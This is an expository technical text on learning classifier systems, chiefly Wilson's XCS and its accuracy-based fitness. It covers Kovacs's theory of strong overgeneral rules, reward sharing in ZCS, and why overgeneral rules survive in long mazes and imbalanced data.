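
new p = p + β(R − p)

In a one-step task, R is the reward. In a longer task, R also includes the discounted highest average prediction on the next step, as in Q-learning, so the program makes the update on that step.

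This procedure has no bids, and every rule predicts the whole payoff, however many others act with it. In ZCS, by contrast, rules divide the reward, so adding more rules to an action set reduces what each one receives. XCS rules share fitness instead. If an action set contains four equally accurate rules, each has a relative accuracy of a quarter.

Choosing parents within a set is called niche breeding. Wilson had suggested it as the remedy for crowding when he introduced ZCS. XCS originally bred rules within the match set, but in 1998 Wilson moved breeding to the action set because a useful generalization for one action may be a poor one for another.

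### From error to accuracy

Wilson tried at least three ways of converting error into accuracy. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown trace the changes in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins* (2011), drawing partly on their correspondence with him. In all three, a rule with error below a threshold e₀ has an accuracy of 1.

In the first version, which Wilson never published, all other rules had the same low accuracy, such as 0.1. This gave the genetic algorithm little guidance, because a nearly reliable rule had the same accuracy as a very unreliable one.

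The 1995 paper used an exponential function for errors above the threshold:

accuracy = exp[(ln a)(e − e₀) / e₀]

Here a is a constant between 0 and 1. Accuracy equals a when the error is twice the threshold e₀, and it is multiplied by a again each time the error grows by another e₀.

By mid-1998, Wilson had replaced this with a power law:

accuracy = α(e / e₀)^−ν

The constant α might be 0.1, and ν is typically 5. The table compares the three functions with a threshold of 10 and both a and α set to 0.1.

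| Error | Step function | Exponential, 1995 | Power law, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.040 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 200 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 500 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Under the exponential function, the effect of doubling an error depends on the error's initial size. Going from 12 to 24 divides accuracy by 16, while going from 100 to 200 divides it by ten billion. The power law divides accuracy by 32 in both cases. Wilson wanted this consistency because the exponential function did not separate small errors well enough. Errors are small when the reward is many steps away, because discounting makes the predictions small.

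Basing fitness on accuracy can fail if the function is not steep enough for small differences in accuracy to make a large difference to breeding. Kovacs and colleagues studied UCS, a relative of XCS for tasks in which the program is told the right answer. A rule's fitness in UCS is the fraction of cases it gets right, raised to the power ν. A rule that is right half the time therefore has 1/32 of a perfect rule's fitness when ν is 5, and 1/1024 when ν is 10. In the group's earlier tests on the 11-bit multiplexer, performance on the training data stayed at its initial random level when ν was 5 but reached 100% when ν was 10 or more.

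### A rule that is right half the time

The six-bit multiplexer is a smaller version of the 11-bit task described earlier, with two address bits followed by four data bits. Suppose a right answer earns 1000 and a wrong one earns nothing. The rule "if 00####, answer 0" ignores the third bit, which the address 00 selects, so the rule is right half the time.

Its prediction settles around 500. Whether the payoff is 1000 or 0, the prediction is then wrong by 500. Even if the prediction drifts to 600, the two possible errors are 400 and 600, which still average 500. The power law gives the rule an accuracy of

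0.1 × (500 / 10)⁻⁵ = 0.00000000032

If a rule from another task always earns 200, its prediction settles at 200 and its error at zero, so its accuracy is 1, about three billion times that of the unreliable rule. If both rules were in the same strength-based population, with strengths proportional to average payoff, the unreliable rule would be two and a half times as likely to become a parent.

XCS measures a rule's relative accuracy only against the other rules in the action set, so it would not compare these two rules directly. In the multiplexer, the overgeneral rule's competitor is the more specific rule "if 000###, answer 0", which always earns 1000. Whenever this rule and the overgeneral one are in the same action set, the specific rule gets almost all of the fitness. Pier Luca Lanzi, of the Politecnico di Milano, points out that a rule with no competitors has high relative accuracy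 even if it is inaccurate, which is one way overgeneral rules can survive in XCS.

An overgeneral rule's low accuracy also weakens its influence on behaviour. If the specific rule predicts 1000 and the overgeneral one predicts 500, the fitness-weighted average of their predictions is close to 1000.

A rule that is always wrong gets high fitness under this scheme. "If 001###, answer 0" always receives a payoff of 0, so its payoff prediction of 0 is perfectly accurate. XCS keeps such rules and uses them to identify actions to avoid. Wilson wanted a complete map from every combination of input and action to its payoff, whereas strength-based systems concentrate on the actions with the highest payoffs.

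Default rules do badly in XCS. In the sensor example, the default that answers "yes" to everything is right seven times out of eight. If a right answer earns 1000, the default predicts 875 with an average error of about 219, so its accuracy is about one fifty-millionth. An exception rule for "no" cannot protect it, because the program sometimes tries "yes" at random in the cases the exception covers, and then updates the default.

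### Why accurate general rules spread

General rules have an advantage because they appear in more action sets, where breeding takes place, not because the fitness formula rewards wildcards.

The rules "if 000###, answer 0" and "if 0000##, answer 0" are both always right, but the first matches eight of the 64 possible inputs and the second only four. The two rules are equally likely to become parents on the four inputs they share, but only the more general rule can breed on the other four. Deletion draws on the whole population, so matching fewer inputs does not protect the specific rule from it, and copies of the general rule gradually replace the specific one.

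Under Wilson's generalization hypothesis, rules in XCS should become more general until another wildcard would make their predictions inaccurate. Kovacs extended this in 1997 with the optimality hypothesis, which holds that XCS can evolve a complete, accurate and maximally general description of a task.

Martin Butz and colleagues analysed this pressure mathematically in 2004. Suppose a fraction s of the positions in the population's conditions are specified, meaning that they are not wildcards, and that the rules are otherwise random. A specified position matches an input bit half the time, and a wildcard always matches. Among the rules that do match, the specified fraction is therefore

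s / (2 − s)

If half the positions in the population are specified, only a third are specified in a typical action set. Because parents come from action sets, their offspring are more general than the average rule. Mutation tends to make rules more specific while fewer than two-thirds of positions are specified, because a mutated wildcard always becomes a 0 or a 1, but a mutated 0 or 1 becomes a wildcard only half the time.

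These two pressures alone would make rules far too general. If all rules were equally fit and mutation changed 4% of positions, the population would settle with only about 8% of its positions specified. The same process that spreads useful general rules also favours overgeneral ones, so differences in accuracy have to keep the overgeneral rules from spreading.

In the six-bit multiplexer, those differences are small at first. The table shows a rule with action 0 as it gains the three specified positions it needs.

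| Condition | Inputs matched | Right answers | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ###### | 64 | 50% | 500 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| ##0### | 32 | 62.5% | 469 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0#0### | 16 | 75% | 375 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 000### | 8 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The first step raises accuracy by 38% but halves the number of inputs on which the rule can reproduce. Only the last step makes the advantage overwhelming. Bull describes how this creates a dilemma in choosing a starting population, because the rules must be general enough to cover the possible inputs but specific enough for differences in accuracy to guide the search. In 2006, Butz showed that when XCS meets these and related conditions, it can learn a certain class of logical functions with high probability in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

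Later versions of XCS also remove unnecessary specific rules by subsumption. Suppose the program has used "if 000###, answer 0" many times and found it accurate, and breeding then produces "if 0000##, answer 0". The old rule already covers every case the new one does, so the program discards the new rule and adds one to a count of the old rule's copies. Subsumption can also run within an action set, where an accurate general rule absorbs narrower ones. The general rule must first pass the accuracy test, so a rule known to be wrong half the time cannot absorb more reliable ones.

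### Multiplexers and Woods2

Wilson tested XCS on multiplexers, where the reward is immediate, and on a maze called Woods2, where the reward can take several moves to reach. Together, they tested whether XCS could find accurate generalizations and still do so when payoffs depended on its own later predictions. Bull reports that XCS evolved maximally general solutions in these experiments.

For the six-bit multiplexer with only two payoff levels, such a solution contains 16 rules. Eight give the right answer, one for each combination of address and bit value, and eight give the wrong one. Each rule specifies three positions, and together they cover all 128 combinations of input and answer. The corresponding solution for the 11-bit version needs 32 rules, compared with nine for the default hierarchy described earlier, but each rule is reliable on its own.

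Woods2 resembles the grid mazes Wilson used for ZCS, but it has two kinds of food and two kinds of obstacle. The animat's input has three bits for each of the eight neighbouring cells, 24 in all. Many of these bits are irrelevant to any particular decision. If food lies to the north, for example, the best move is north whatever kind of food it is and whatever the other seven cells contain, so an accurate rule needs to specify only one of the 24 bits.

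The maze also shows that a rule can make only correct moves and still count as inaccurate in XCS. With the discount of 0.71 used in ZCS, a correct move is worth 1000 next to the food and 710 one cell further away. A rule that makes the correct move equally often in both places predicts 855, which is off by 145 each time, so its accuracy is less than one millionth. XCS therefore favours separate rules for the two distances, even where a single rule would produce the same behaviour.

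### Accuracy and the disappearance of message parasites

XCS, like ZCS, has no message list. This, more than its accuracy-based fitness, is why XCS has no parasite rules that survive by posting messages. Wilson first removed the list in 1985, in ANIMAT.

If Wilson had kept the message list, accuracy-based fitness would have exposed some parasites and missed others. The parasite in the invented memory task received different payoffs after red and green lights, so its predictions would have been poor. But Holland's "more interesting case" was a parasite that always fires alongside the stage-setting rule. In the earlier calculation, each of these two rules received 25 every time, so the parasite would predict 25 with no error and be rated as highly as the stage-setting rule.

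Accuracy-based fitness does help with parasites that depend on an overgeneral rule. In Grefenstette's ten-state example, the parasite R4 gained its strength from the overgeneral rule R6. Under accuracy-based fitness, separate rules for the winning and losing positions would replace R6 if breeding discovered them. The rule for the losing position would predict 0, so R4 would lose its source of strength. The same reasoning applies to Westerdale's freeloader h, which depended on the overgeneral rule b.

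### Giving XCS a memory

Basic XCS has no messages, so it cannot tell apart two places that produce the same input. In *Adding memory to XCS*, Lanzi (1998) therefore gave it a register of a few bits and called the result XCSM. Wilson had proposed this kind of memory, and Cliff and Ross had already added it to ZCS.

Lanzi tested XCSM in mazes with two and four ambiguous positions. It easily found optimal solutions in the simpler mazes, and its performance was very stable when he changed the size of the register. In more complex mazes it sometimes failed to find an optimal solution.

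Lanzi and Wilson (2000), in *Toward optimal classifier system performance in non-Markov environments*, obtained near-optimal performance in harder mazes by making two changes. The program still explored movements at random, but it chose changes to the register deterministically. They also gave the register more bits than the program strictly needed to tell the ambiguous places apart.

The invented task with red and green lights suggests why random changes to the register could be harmful. Suppose one rule sets a bit to 1 after a red light and to 0 after a green one, and a second rule presses left when the bit is 1. If a correct response earns 1000, the second rule always earns 1000 and is perfectly accurate. If the program instead sets the bit at random on half the trials, the second rule is right only three times out of four. Its error rises to 375 and its accuracy falls to about 1/740,000,000.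 Since fitness depends on accuracy, the program may discard a rule that uses the register correctly because the bit was sometimes set at random.

Spare bits may help by making a workable code easier to find. Two bits allow twelve ways to give two places different labels, compared with only two ways for one bit. With one bit, rules that settle on opposite conventions will conflict.

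## When overgeneral rules win: Kovacs's theory and the defence of strength

XCS succeeded on tasks where strength-based systems had failed, but it also bred and deleted rules differently, so its success did not prove that strength had been the problem. Tim Kovacs took up the question in his doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, which Springer later published as *Strength or Accuracy* (2004). He drastically simplified the classifier system to find out exactly when an overgeneral rule beats a correct one. Kovacs (2004) acknowledges in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* that this makes his analysis qualitative. It identifies the conditions under which a harmful rule can win, but not how often it will.

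### Two meanings of "overgeneral"

A task with two states and two actions is enough to show the problem. The rewards below come from Bull and Hurst, who calculate the strength of general rules as Kovacs did. In this example, the actions are left and right, and both states are equally common.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 3000 | 1000 |
| State 1 | 8 | 1000 |

The correct action in each state is the one that earns more, so the system should go left in state 0 and right in state 1. Only six rules are possible.

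| Rule | Payoff | In a strength-based system | In XCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 0, left | 3000 | Correct | Accurate |
| If 0, right | 1000 | Incorrect | Accurate |
| If 1, right | 1000 | Correct | Accurate |
| If 1, left | 8 | Incorrect | Accurate |
| If #, left | 3000 or 8 | Overgeneral | Overgeneral |
| If #, right | 1000 | Overgeneral | Accurate |

The last two columns differ because the systems have different goals. A strength-based system needs rules that choose good actions, so a rule is overgeneral if its action is correct in only some of the states it matches. XCS needs rules that predict payoff, so a rule is overgeneral if no single prediction fits all the states it matches. Kovacs argued for separate definitions in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (2001).

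The rule "if #, right" shows why one definition does not work for both. It makes the wrong move in state 0, but it earns 1000 in both states, so XCS can predict its payoff perfectly. The Woods2 rule makes only correct moves, but it makes them at different distances from the food, so XCS cannot predict its payoff perfectly.

Kovacs then distinguished two ways in which an overgeneral rule can beat a correct one. A strong overgeneral has more strength than a correct rule that competes with it to choose the action, and a fit overgeneral has more fitness than a correct rule that competes with it to reproduce. Where strength is also used as fitness, a strong overgeneral will usually be fit too. In XCS, a strong overgeneral can have low fitness because fitness is based on accuracy. "If #, left" predicts an average payoff of 1504, more than the 1000 predicted by "if 1, right", but its prediction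 is wrong by 1496 every time. With the settings used earlier, its accuracy is about a trillionth of a reliable rule's.

### When the wrong rule is stronger

In a system that breeds by strength, the overgeneral rule "if #, left" has a strength of 1504 and "if 1, right" has a strength of 1000. The overgeneral rule is therefore more likely to choose the action in state 1, where it earns 8, and about 1.5 times as likely as the other rule to become a parent.

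To find the general condition, let C be the reward for the correct action in the state where the overgeneral rule is right. In the other state, let c be the reward for the correct action and w the reward for the overgeneral rule's wrong one. The overgeneral rule is stronger than the correct rule it competes with if

(C + w) / 2 > c

which is the same as

C − c > c − w

The left side is how much more the correct action earns in one state than in the other, and the right side is how much reward the mistake loses. Here the difference is 2000 and the mistake loses 992, so "if #, left" is a strong overgeneral. If C were 1500 instead of 3000, the overgeneral rule's average would be 754 and the correct rule would be stronger.

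A task needs at least two states and two actions to produce a strong overgeneral. A rule cannot be right in one state and wrong in another if there is only one state, and no choice is wrong if there is only one action.

The condition changes if the rule fires more often in one state. If a fraction q of its firings happen in the state where it is right, the condition becomes

q(C − c) > (1 − q)(c − w)

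Suppose the wrong action receives no reward. If the overgeneral rule fires equally often in both states, it wins only if C is more than twice c. If nine in ten of its firings are in the higher-reward state, C needs to be only about 11% larger than c. Rare states with modest rewards are therefore especially vulnerable to overgeneral rules.

The overgeneral rule's strength depends on how often it fires in each state, which depends on its competitor. If "if 1, right" wins half the time in state 1, "if #, left" fires in state 0 two-thirds of the time, and its strength rises from 1504 to about 2003. The overgeneral rule becomes stronger because the correct rule prevents some of its mistakes.

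### Why correct actions earn different amounts

If correct actions earn the same in every state, C − c is zero. A mistake always earns less than the correct action, so the inequality cannot hold. The same is true for any number of states, because an overgeneral rule's strength averages some rewards equal to c and some below it, so it must be less than c. Kovacs calls a reward function biased if correct actions earn different amounts in different states. Strong overgenerals require such a bias, although a small bias may not be enough to produce them.

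In a one-step task, the designer can avoid bias by giving every right answer the same reward. But there can be good reasons not to, which Kovacs considered in *Strength or Accuracy?* (2000). For example, Goldberg had given at least twice as much reward for detecting a leak as for recognising normal operation. If a false alarm received no reward, a rule that reported leaks and was wrong half the time would still average at least as much reward as the best possible rule for normal operation.

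Equal rewards do not prevent bias in a task with several steps. Kovacs showed that all but trivial tasks of this kind have biased values, even if the only reward comes at the end, because discounting is enough to create the bias.

With the discount used in ZCS, correct moves in the two cells nearest the food are worth 1000 and 710. A move into a tree in the further cell wastes a step, so it is worth 71% of 710, or 504. A rule that moves correctly in the nearer cell but hits a tree in the further one averages 752 if it fires equally often in both, so it is stronger than a rule worth 710 that moves correctly in the further cell.

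A gentler discount does not prevent this. If each step multiplies value by γ, the values of the three moves are in the proportions 1, γ and γ², and the overgeneral rule is stronger if

(1 + γ²) / 2 > γ

This rearranges to (1 − γ)² > 0, which is true for every discount factor below 1. The overgeneral rule's margin shrinks as γ approaches 1 and disappears only at γ = 1, when a wasted step no longer reduces the value of later reward and there is no reason to avoid it.

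Subtracting the average reward per step, as Zang and colleagues did, does not remove the bias either. If one cell is two steps nearer the goal than another, its correct move is worth two steps' average reward more than the other cell's, while hitting a tree lowers the value of a move by only one step's average reward.

### XCS and its strength-based twin

To isolate the effect of fitness, Kovacs built SB-XCS, a version of XCS that bred rules by strength and otherwise stayed as close to the original as possible. He introduced it in *XCS's Strength-Based Twin* (Kovacs, 2002). Comparing XCS with SB-XCS is fairer than comparing it with ZCS, which differs from XCS in many other ways.

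Kovacs found that strong overgenerals are fit in SB-XCS but not in XCS, because strength-based fitness is vulnerable to differences in the size of rewards. Accuracy-based fitness is instead vulnerable to differences in the variability of rewards. By making rewards vary more in some states than in others, he could design overgenerals that were fit in XCS but not in SB-XCS.

His theory implies that the twins should differ more on some of Wilson's tests than on others. Strong overgenerals cannot arise in the six-bit multiplexer, where every correct answer receives the same reward, but discounting makes them possible in the maze Woods2. A strength-based system could therefore do well on multiplexers and still fail in a maze.

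Success on small multiplexers is also weak evidence that breeding works at all. In *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, Kovacs and Kerber restricted a system to its initial random rules and still obtained high accuracy on small logical functions.

Kovacs concluded in 2000 that accuracy-based fitness appeared to have several significant advantages. One was that XCS keeps predictions for poor actions, which gives it some basis for deciding when to explore and when to use what it already knows.

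### Sharing the reward

The calculations so far assume that a rule receives the full reward no matter how many other rules act with it. In ZCS, rules that act together split the reward, and this changes which rules succeed.

Horn, Goldberg and Deb (1994), in *Implicit niching in a learning classifier system*, examined how a system can keep a varied set of rules when selection favours those that receive the most reward. They argued that sharing rewards creates niches without a separate mechanism to protect them, because each rule receives less when more rules share the same reward.

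A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 50 rules, 25 of each of two kinds that never match the same input. One kind earns 1000 and the other 200, and the genetic algorithm replaces the whole population each generation, choosing parents in proportion to income.

Without sharing, each rule of the richer kind has five times as many offspring as each of the poorer kind. The poorer kind falls from half the population to a sixth, then to a twenty-sixth, and after three generations its expected number of copies is below one.

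With sharing, the poorer kind receives 200 in total, however many copies it has, provided it has at least one. Each new rule therefore has a one-in-six chance of belonging to it, and a population of 50 should contain about eight copies. The chance of losing them all by bad luck is (5/6)⁵⁰ per generation, or about once in 9,000 generations. With only 20 rules, it would happen about once in 38 generations. Sharing can therefore preserve a low-reward niche for a long time if the population is large enough.

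Horn and colleagues also calculated how long niches would last, using a model in which chance could eliminate a rule. Robert Smith and Manuel Valenzuela-Rendón had found in 1989 that a system needed some form of sharing or niching to cover a difficult task. These studies support sharing as a way to maintain useful rules, but a system must also prevent overgeneral rules from taking over.

### The two-state task with shared rewards

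Bull and Hurst applied sharing to the two-state task. In their first model, each rule's fitness is its current share of the reward, and a general rule's fitness is the average of its shares in the two states. They started with 400 rules, divided equally among the six kinds. Without sharing, "if 0, left" took over the whole population, leaving no rule for state 1. With sharing, four kinds survived, but "if #, left" did not.

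The figures below, calculated from their equations, show why. The settled numbers of rules add up to 399 because of rounding.

| Rule | Income without sharing | Shared income at the start | Shared income once settled | Number of rules once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 0, left | 3000 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 267 |
| If 0, right | 1000 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 44 |
| If 1, right | 1000 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 44 |
| If #, right | 1000 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 44 |
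| If #, left | 1504 | 11.3 | At most 9.6 | None |
| If 1, left | 8 | 0.06 | At most 8 | None |

At the start, the overgeneral rule "if #, left" still earns more than "if 1, right". But "if 0, left" earns twice as much as the overgeneral rule, so it multiplies faster and reduces each rule's share of the reward of 3000. Once the population has settled, the overgeneral rule can earn no more in state 0 than the other rules earn in the states they match. It still earns almost nothing in state 1, so its average is too low for it to survive.

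Sharing therefore removes the advantage in Kovacs's inequality, which came from the large reward in state 0, but only after the number of rules has had time to adjust. Breeding or deletion may eliminate "if 1, right" before sharing can protect it. Bull and Hurst's model cannot show this loss because it allows fractions of a rule, so a rare rule never disappears by chance.

The settled population does not guarantee good choices either. If the system chose actions by a lottery weighted by total fitness, it would go right almost every time in state 1 but left only 75% of the time in state 0, where the two groups of rules have total fitnesses of 3000 and 1000. It would have to choose the strongest group every time to be correct in both states.

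Sharing also worked less well when Bull and Hurst raised the reward for going left in state 1 from 8 to 800. Going right was still correct, but the overgeneral rule became more common than any correct rule for that state. A reward of 8 cannot support even one rule at the settled income, whereas 800 can support dozens. The overgeneral rule can therefore earn a full share in both states, so its mistake in state 1 no longer reduces its income.

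Bull and Hurst then used a more realistic model in which strength changes gradually, as it does in ZCS. When each update moved strength a fifth of the way towards the latest payoff, the overgeneral rule became common at first but then declined, and the population settled on the best solution, "if 0, left" and "if 1, right". When each update moved strength four-fifths of the way, the overgeneral rule again outnumbered the correct rules for state 1. The results were similar when 398 of the 400 starting rules were general, although the one-fifth setting took longer to reach the best solution.

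The faster setting was not always worse, so the right speed depends on the task. In a two-step version of the task, the model found a good solution at both speeds, and a single general rule that solved both steps made up more of the population at the faster one.

### ZCS with other settings

Bull and Hurst next tested ZCS itself. In Wilson's maze Woods1, where the best possible average is 1.7 steps, the original settings gave about 3 steps. New settings, including the faster update, reduced this to about 1.9. When they turned off the breeding of new rules and had the system always choose the strongest action, the new settings reached the optimum, while the original settings gave 2.3 steps. Both the settings and the method of choosing actions therefore mattered.

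The long corridor was a more direct test of Kovacs's concern, because Cliff and Ross had blamed overgeneral rules for the failures there. With their larger population and faster update, Bull and Hurst found fewer rules for cells further from the food, but the rules for the correct moves had roughly equal strength in every cell. Sharing should produce this result, even though the reward that rules share is much smaller far from the food.

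Bull and Hurst also ran the corridor with an 80% chance, instead of 33%, that each position in a new rule would be a wildcard. This produced far more overgeneral rules, but performance barely changed. This result is the strongest evidence for their claim that badly chosen settings caused the failures, not overgeneral rules themselves. Still, the system reached the optimum only after they switched off breeding and the action lottery together, so the result does not show how much of the earlier shortfall came from new rules that were too general.

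In Woods101, a maze with two places that look alike, Bull and Hurst gave ZCS one bit of memory. They set each update to move a rule's strength two-fifths of the way toward its target. In the final test, ZCS came close to the optimum of 2.9 steps, compared with 3.5 under the original settings. Bull and Hurst used three different update speeds across the models and mazes, and they left open how hard it would be to tune ZCS for a new task.

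### What remains in dispute

Bull and Hurst objected that Kovacs's 2000 comparison did not consider fitness sharing. The objection is fair, since the calculation that makes "if #, left" a strong overgeneral gives every rule the full reward. Kovacs still called strong overgenerals the "Achilles' heel" of strength-based systems in his 2004 article. His inequality identifies a real danger, but sharing can remove it in some tasks. The disagreement is about how reliably sharing does so when the population is small, breeding is fast or a wrong action earns nearly as much as the right one.

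XCS keeps rules for poor actions. Bull and Hurst argue that either keeping or dropping such rules can be an advantage when the task changes, and they used their model to test this for ZCS.

In one test, they moved the reward of 3000 from going left in state 0 to going right in state 1, and left the other correct and incorrect moves worth 1000 or 8. The model adjusted in about 500 rounds of breeding because the rules it needed were already common. They reasoned that XCS would have more trouble because "if #, right" would no longer earn the same reward in both states, so XCS would have to replace it with two specific rules.

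In the other test, they swapped the rewards for going left in the two states. The model took about 5,000 rounds to adapt because it had kept almost no copies of "if 1, left", which had earned only 8 before the swap. XCS would have kept that rule because its prediction of 8 was accurate, and would only have had to raise the prediction to 3000.

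## Overgeneral rules that survive accuracy-based fitness

In XCS, a large reward no longer helps an overgeneral rule to breed, because fitness depends on how well the rule predicts its payoff. But XCS estimates a rule's accuracy from the payoffs the rule has received so far, and it treats any average error below the tolerance e₀ as zero. An overgeneral rule can therefore survive if its true error is below the tolerance or if XCS underestimates that error. Kovacs and colleagues recount that Wilson meant the tolerance to control where generalization stops.

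Suppose a rule usually receives one payoff but receives a different one in a fraction f of its uses, and let D be the difference between the two. Its prediction settles at a distance of fD from the usual payoff and (1 − f)D from the unusual one, so its average error is

(1 − f) × fD + f × (1 − f)D = 2Df(1 − f)

If payoffs of 1000 and 0 are equally common, the error is 500, as in the multiplexer example. The error is smaller if one payoff is rare or the two are close together.

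### Rarely visited parts of a maze

XCS did well in Woods2, but it failed to find optimal routes in some other mazes. Lanzi (1998) argued in *Generalization in Wilson's classifier system* that its tendency to generalize could be the cause. He hypothesized that XCS fails when the layout of the maze and the way the system explores it leave some areas rarely visited.

XCS can rate an overgeneral rule as accurate if the rule rarely fires in the states where its prediction is wrong. Suppose a rule's move is worth 710 in one cell and 504 in another. If the rule fires equally often in both, its average error is 103, and with a tolerance of 10 its accuracy is less than one millionth. If only one use in 50 happens in the second cell, the error is about 8 and XCS rates the rule as fully accurate. The accurate rules for the second cell also have few chances to breed, because breeding takes place in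 the action sets that form when the system visits that cell.

Lanzi tested his hypothesis with a theoretical tool he called a meta exploration strategy, which changed how the system explored. His experiments supported the hypothesis.

He also proposed an operator called Specify, which repairs overgeneral rules. When the rules in an action set have unusually large errors, Specify copies one of them and replaces some of the copy's wildcards with values from the current input. For example, if the rule "if 00####, answer 0" matches the input 000110, the copy might be "if 000##0, answer 0", which is always right. Specify can speed up the repair of rules that fail often, but it is less useful for rules that seldom match the inputs they get wrong, because their recorded errors may be too small to trigger the operator.

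### Payoffs far from the goal

Long paths cause trouble even if the system visits every cell equally often, because discounting shrinks the differences between payoffs far from the food.

The table below applies this to the corridor that Cliff and Ross used, with a reward of 1000 and a discount of 0.71. The rule in the table moves the animat correctly in one cell but into a tree in the next cell out. The figures assume that the rule fires equally often in both cells and that the animat makes no other mistakes.

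| Cell where the rule is right | Cell where it hits a tree | Rule's prediction | Rule's average error | Prediction of a correct rule in the further cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 752 | 248 | 710 |
| 6 | 7 | 136 | 45 | 128 |
| 11 | 12 | 24.5 | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| 17 | 18 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The rule is a strong overgeneral in every row. Near the food, its large error leaves it almost no influence in XCS. From cells 11 and 12 outwards, however, its error is below a tolerance of 10. There, XCS rates it as highly as the correct rule and may select the move into the tree.

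Wilson's power law does not help here, because it applies only to errors above the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance to 1 would move the problem to cells 18 and 19. It would also make the test stricter near the food, where payoffs can easily vary by more than 1 while the system is still learning.

Alwyn Barry made the tolerance relative to the payoff. His *Limits in Long Path Learning with XCS* (2003) summarised experiments in which XCS had difficulty even in simple environments with moderate delays before the reward. In his first results with the relative tolerance, XCS learned longer paths. In the table, the rule's error is about 33% of its prediction in every row, so a tolerance of 1% of the prediction would identify the rule as inaccurate at any distance.

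Passing rewards back faster did not solve the problem of overgeneral rules. *XCS with Eligibility Traces* (Drugowitsch and Barry, 2005) tested eligibility traces, a standard technique that updates the whole chain of recent actions at every step. The traces carried incorrect predictions back along with the rewards, and performance sometimes fell.

### Updating rules according to their influence

In standard XCS, every rule in an action set corrects its prediction at the same rate, although the system's forecast depends mostly on the fittest rules. Butz, Goldberg and Lanzi, in *Gradient-Based Learning Updates Improve XCS Performance in Multistep Problems*, made the correction proportional to the rule's share of the fitness:

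new p = p + β × (F / total F) × (R − p)

Here F is the rule's fitness, "total F" is the combined fitness of the action set, and R is the payoff, as before. Suppose an accurate rule has 95% of the fitness, an overgeneral rule has the other 5%, and β is 0.2. If the payoff is 250 higher than both rules predicted, the accurate rule's prediction rises by 47.5 and the overgeneral rule's by only 2.5. In standard XCS, both would rise by 50. The overgeneral rule's prediction therefore changes much less, which matters because the prediction in one place affects the payoffs of rules used earlier.

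In *Gradient descent methods in learning classifier systems* (2005), Butz and colleagues wrote that XCS had previously succeeded only on very small problems with delayed rewards. They reported that their new version learned more stably and reliably solved large, difficult mazes.

The name comes from gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a set of numbers in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Wada, Takadama and colleagues (2004), in *Is Gradient Descent Method Effective for XCS?*, pointed out that the new formula does not quite follow this method. A rule's fitness depends on its error, which depends on its prediction, but the formula treats fitness as independent of the prediction.

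Wada and colleagues compared eight versions of the update in Maze6, averaging 20 runs with populations of 3,000 rules. Only Butz's version did better than standard XCS, and it reached the optimum. The one version fully consistent with gradient descent was among the worst. They concluded that the improvement came from a particular combination of features in XCS, not from strict gradient descent.

*Empirical analysis of generalization and learning in XCS with gradient descent* (2007) found that the gradient descent update had no effect on how well XCS generalized, so the method's success in mazes is weak evidence that it removes overgeneral rules. It may instead limit the damage they do to the predictions of other rules. The update could also slow learning, because multiplying β by a fraction lowers the learning rate.

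### A rule that is wrong once in 200 cases

With immediate rewards, the difference between payoffs can stay large, but exceptions can still be too rare to make a rule count as inaccurate. Suppose a right answer earns 1000 and a wrong one earns nothing. A rule that is wrong in a fraction f of cases then has an average error of 2000f(1 − f). The table shows how XCS rates such a rule with an error tolerance of 10.

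| How often the rule is wrong | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 180 | 0.00000005 |
| 1 in 50 | 39 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 150 | 13 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 200 | 9.95 | 1 |

An overgeneral rule that makes one mistake in 200 counts as fully accurate. It then has an advantage over more specific rules that never make a mistake, because it appears in more action sets.

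Subsumption can make this worse. Suppose one rule always gives the common answer and predicts a payoff of 995, while another always gives the rare answer and predicts 5. Both have an error of 9.95. Each can absorb narrower rules that give the same answer, including those that correctly predict the payoff in the exceptional case. In that case, XCS compares 995 with 5 and wrongly gives the common answer.

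A high tolerance is sometimes appropriate. If one in 200 training answers is wrong because of a recording error, the general rule is correct, and specific rules for the exceptions would only memorise the errors. The average error is the same whether or not the exceptions are real, so someone has to decide how rare an exception must be for XCS to ignore it.

### Learning from rare classes

Many real data sets contain far more examples of one class than another, such as card payments, of which only a small minority are fraudulent. *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* (2014) compares this imbalance to the way some positions in a maze are visited more often than others. In both cases, overgeneral rules can take over because they get most of their updates and chances to breed in the common situations.

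In *Mining Imbalanced Data with Learning Classifier Systems*, Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla measured the effect on the 11-bit multiplexer by showing XCS fewer of the inputs whose correct answer is 1. They used 800 rules and a tolerance of 1, and averaged ten runs of a million steps. The average error in the table is the theoretical value for a rule made entirely of wildcards.

| Common cases per rare case | Theoretical average error | Rare cases answered correctly | Overgeneral rules in the final population |
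|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 111 | 100% | Few |
| 32 | 59 | About 95%, and 100% after another million steps | Not stated |
| 64 | 30 | Below 20% | About 15% |
| 128 | 15 | None | About 90% |
| 256 | 8 | None | All |

By the formula, an overgeneral rule's error should stay above the tolerance of 1 until there are about 2,000 common cases for every rare one, but XCS failed at much lower ratios. In one run with 128 common cases per rare case, two rules made entirely of wildcards, one for each answer, filled 751 of the 800 places in the population. Their recorded errors were almost zero, although the theoretical value was 15.

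Overgeneral rules survive partly because XCS gives more weight to recent payoffs. With a learning rate of 0.2, a rare case raises the recorded error of the "always answer 0" rule to about 200. After about 34 common cases in a row, the error is below 1 again. With 128 common cases per rare case, XCS therefore treats the rule as accurate roughly three-quarters of the time.

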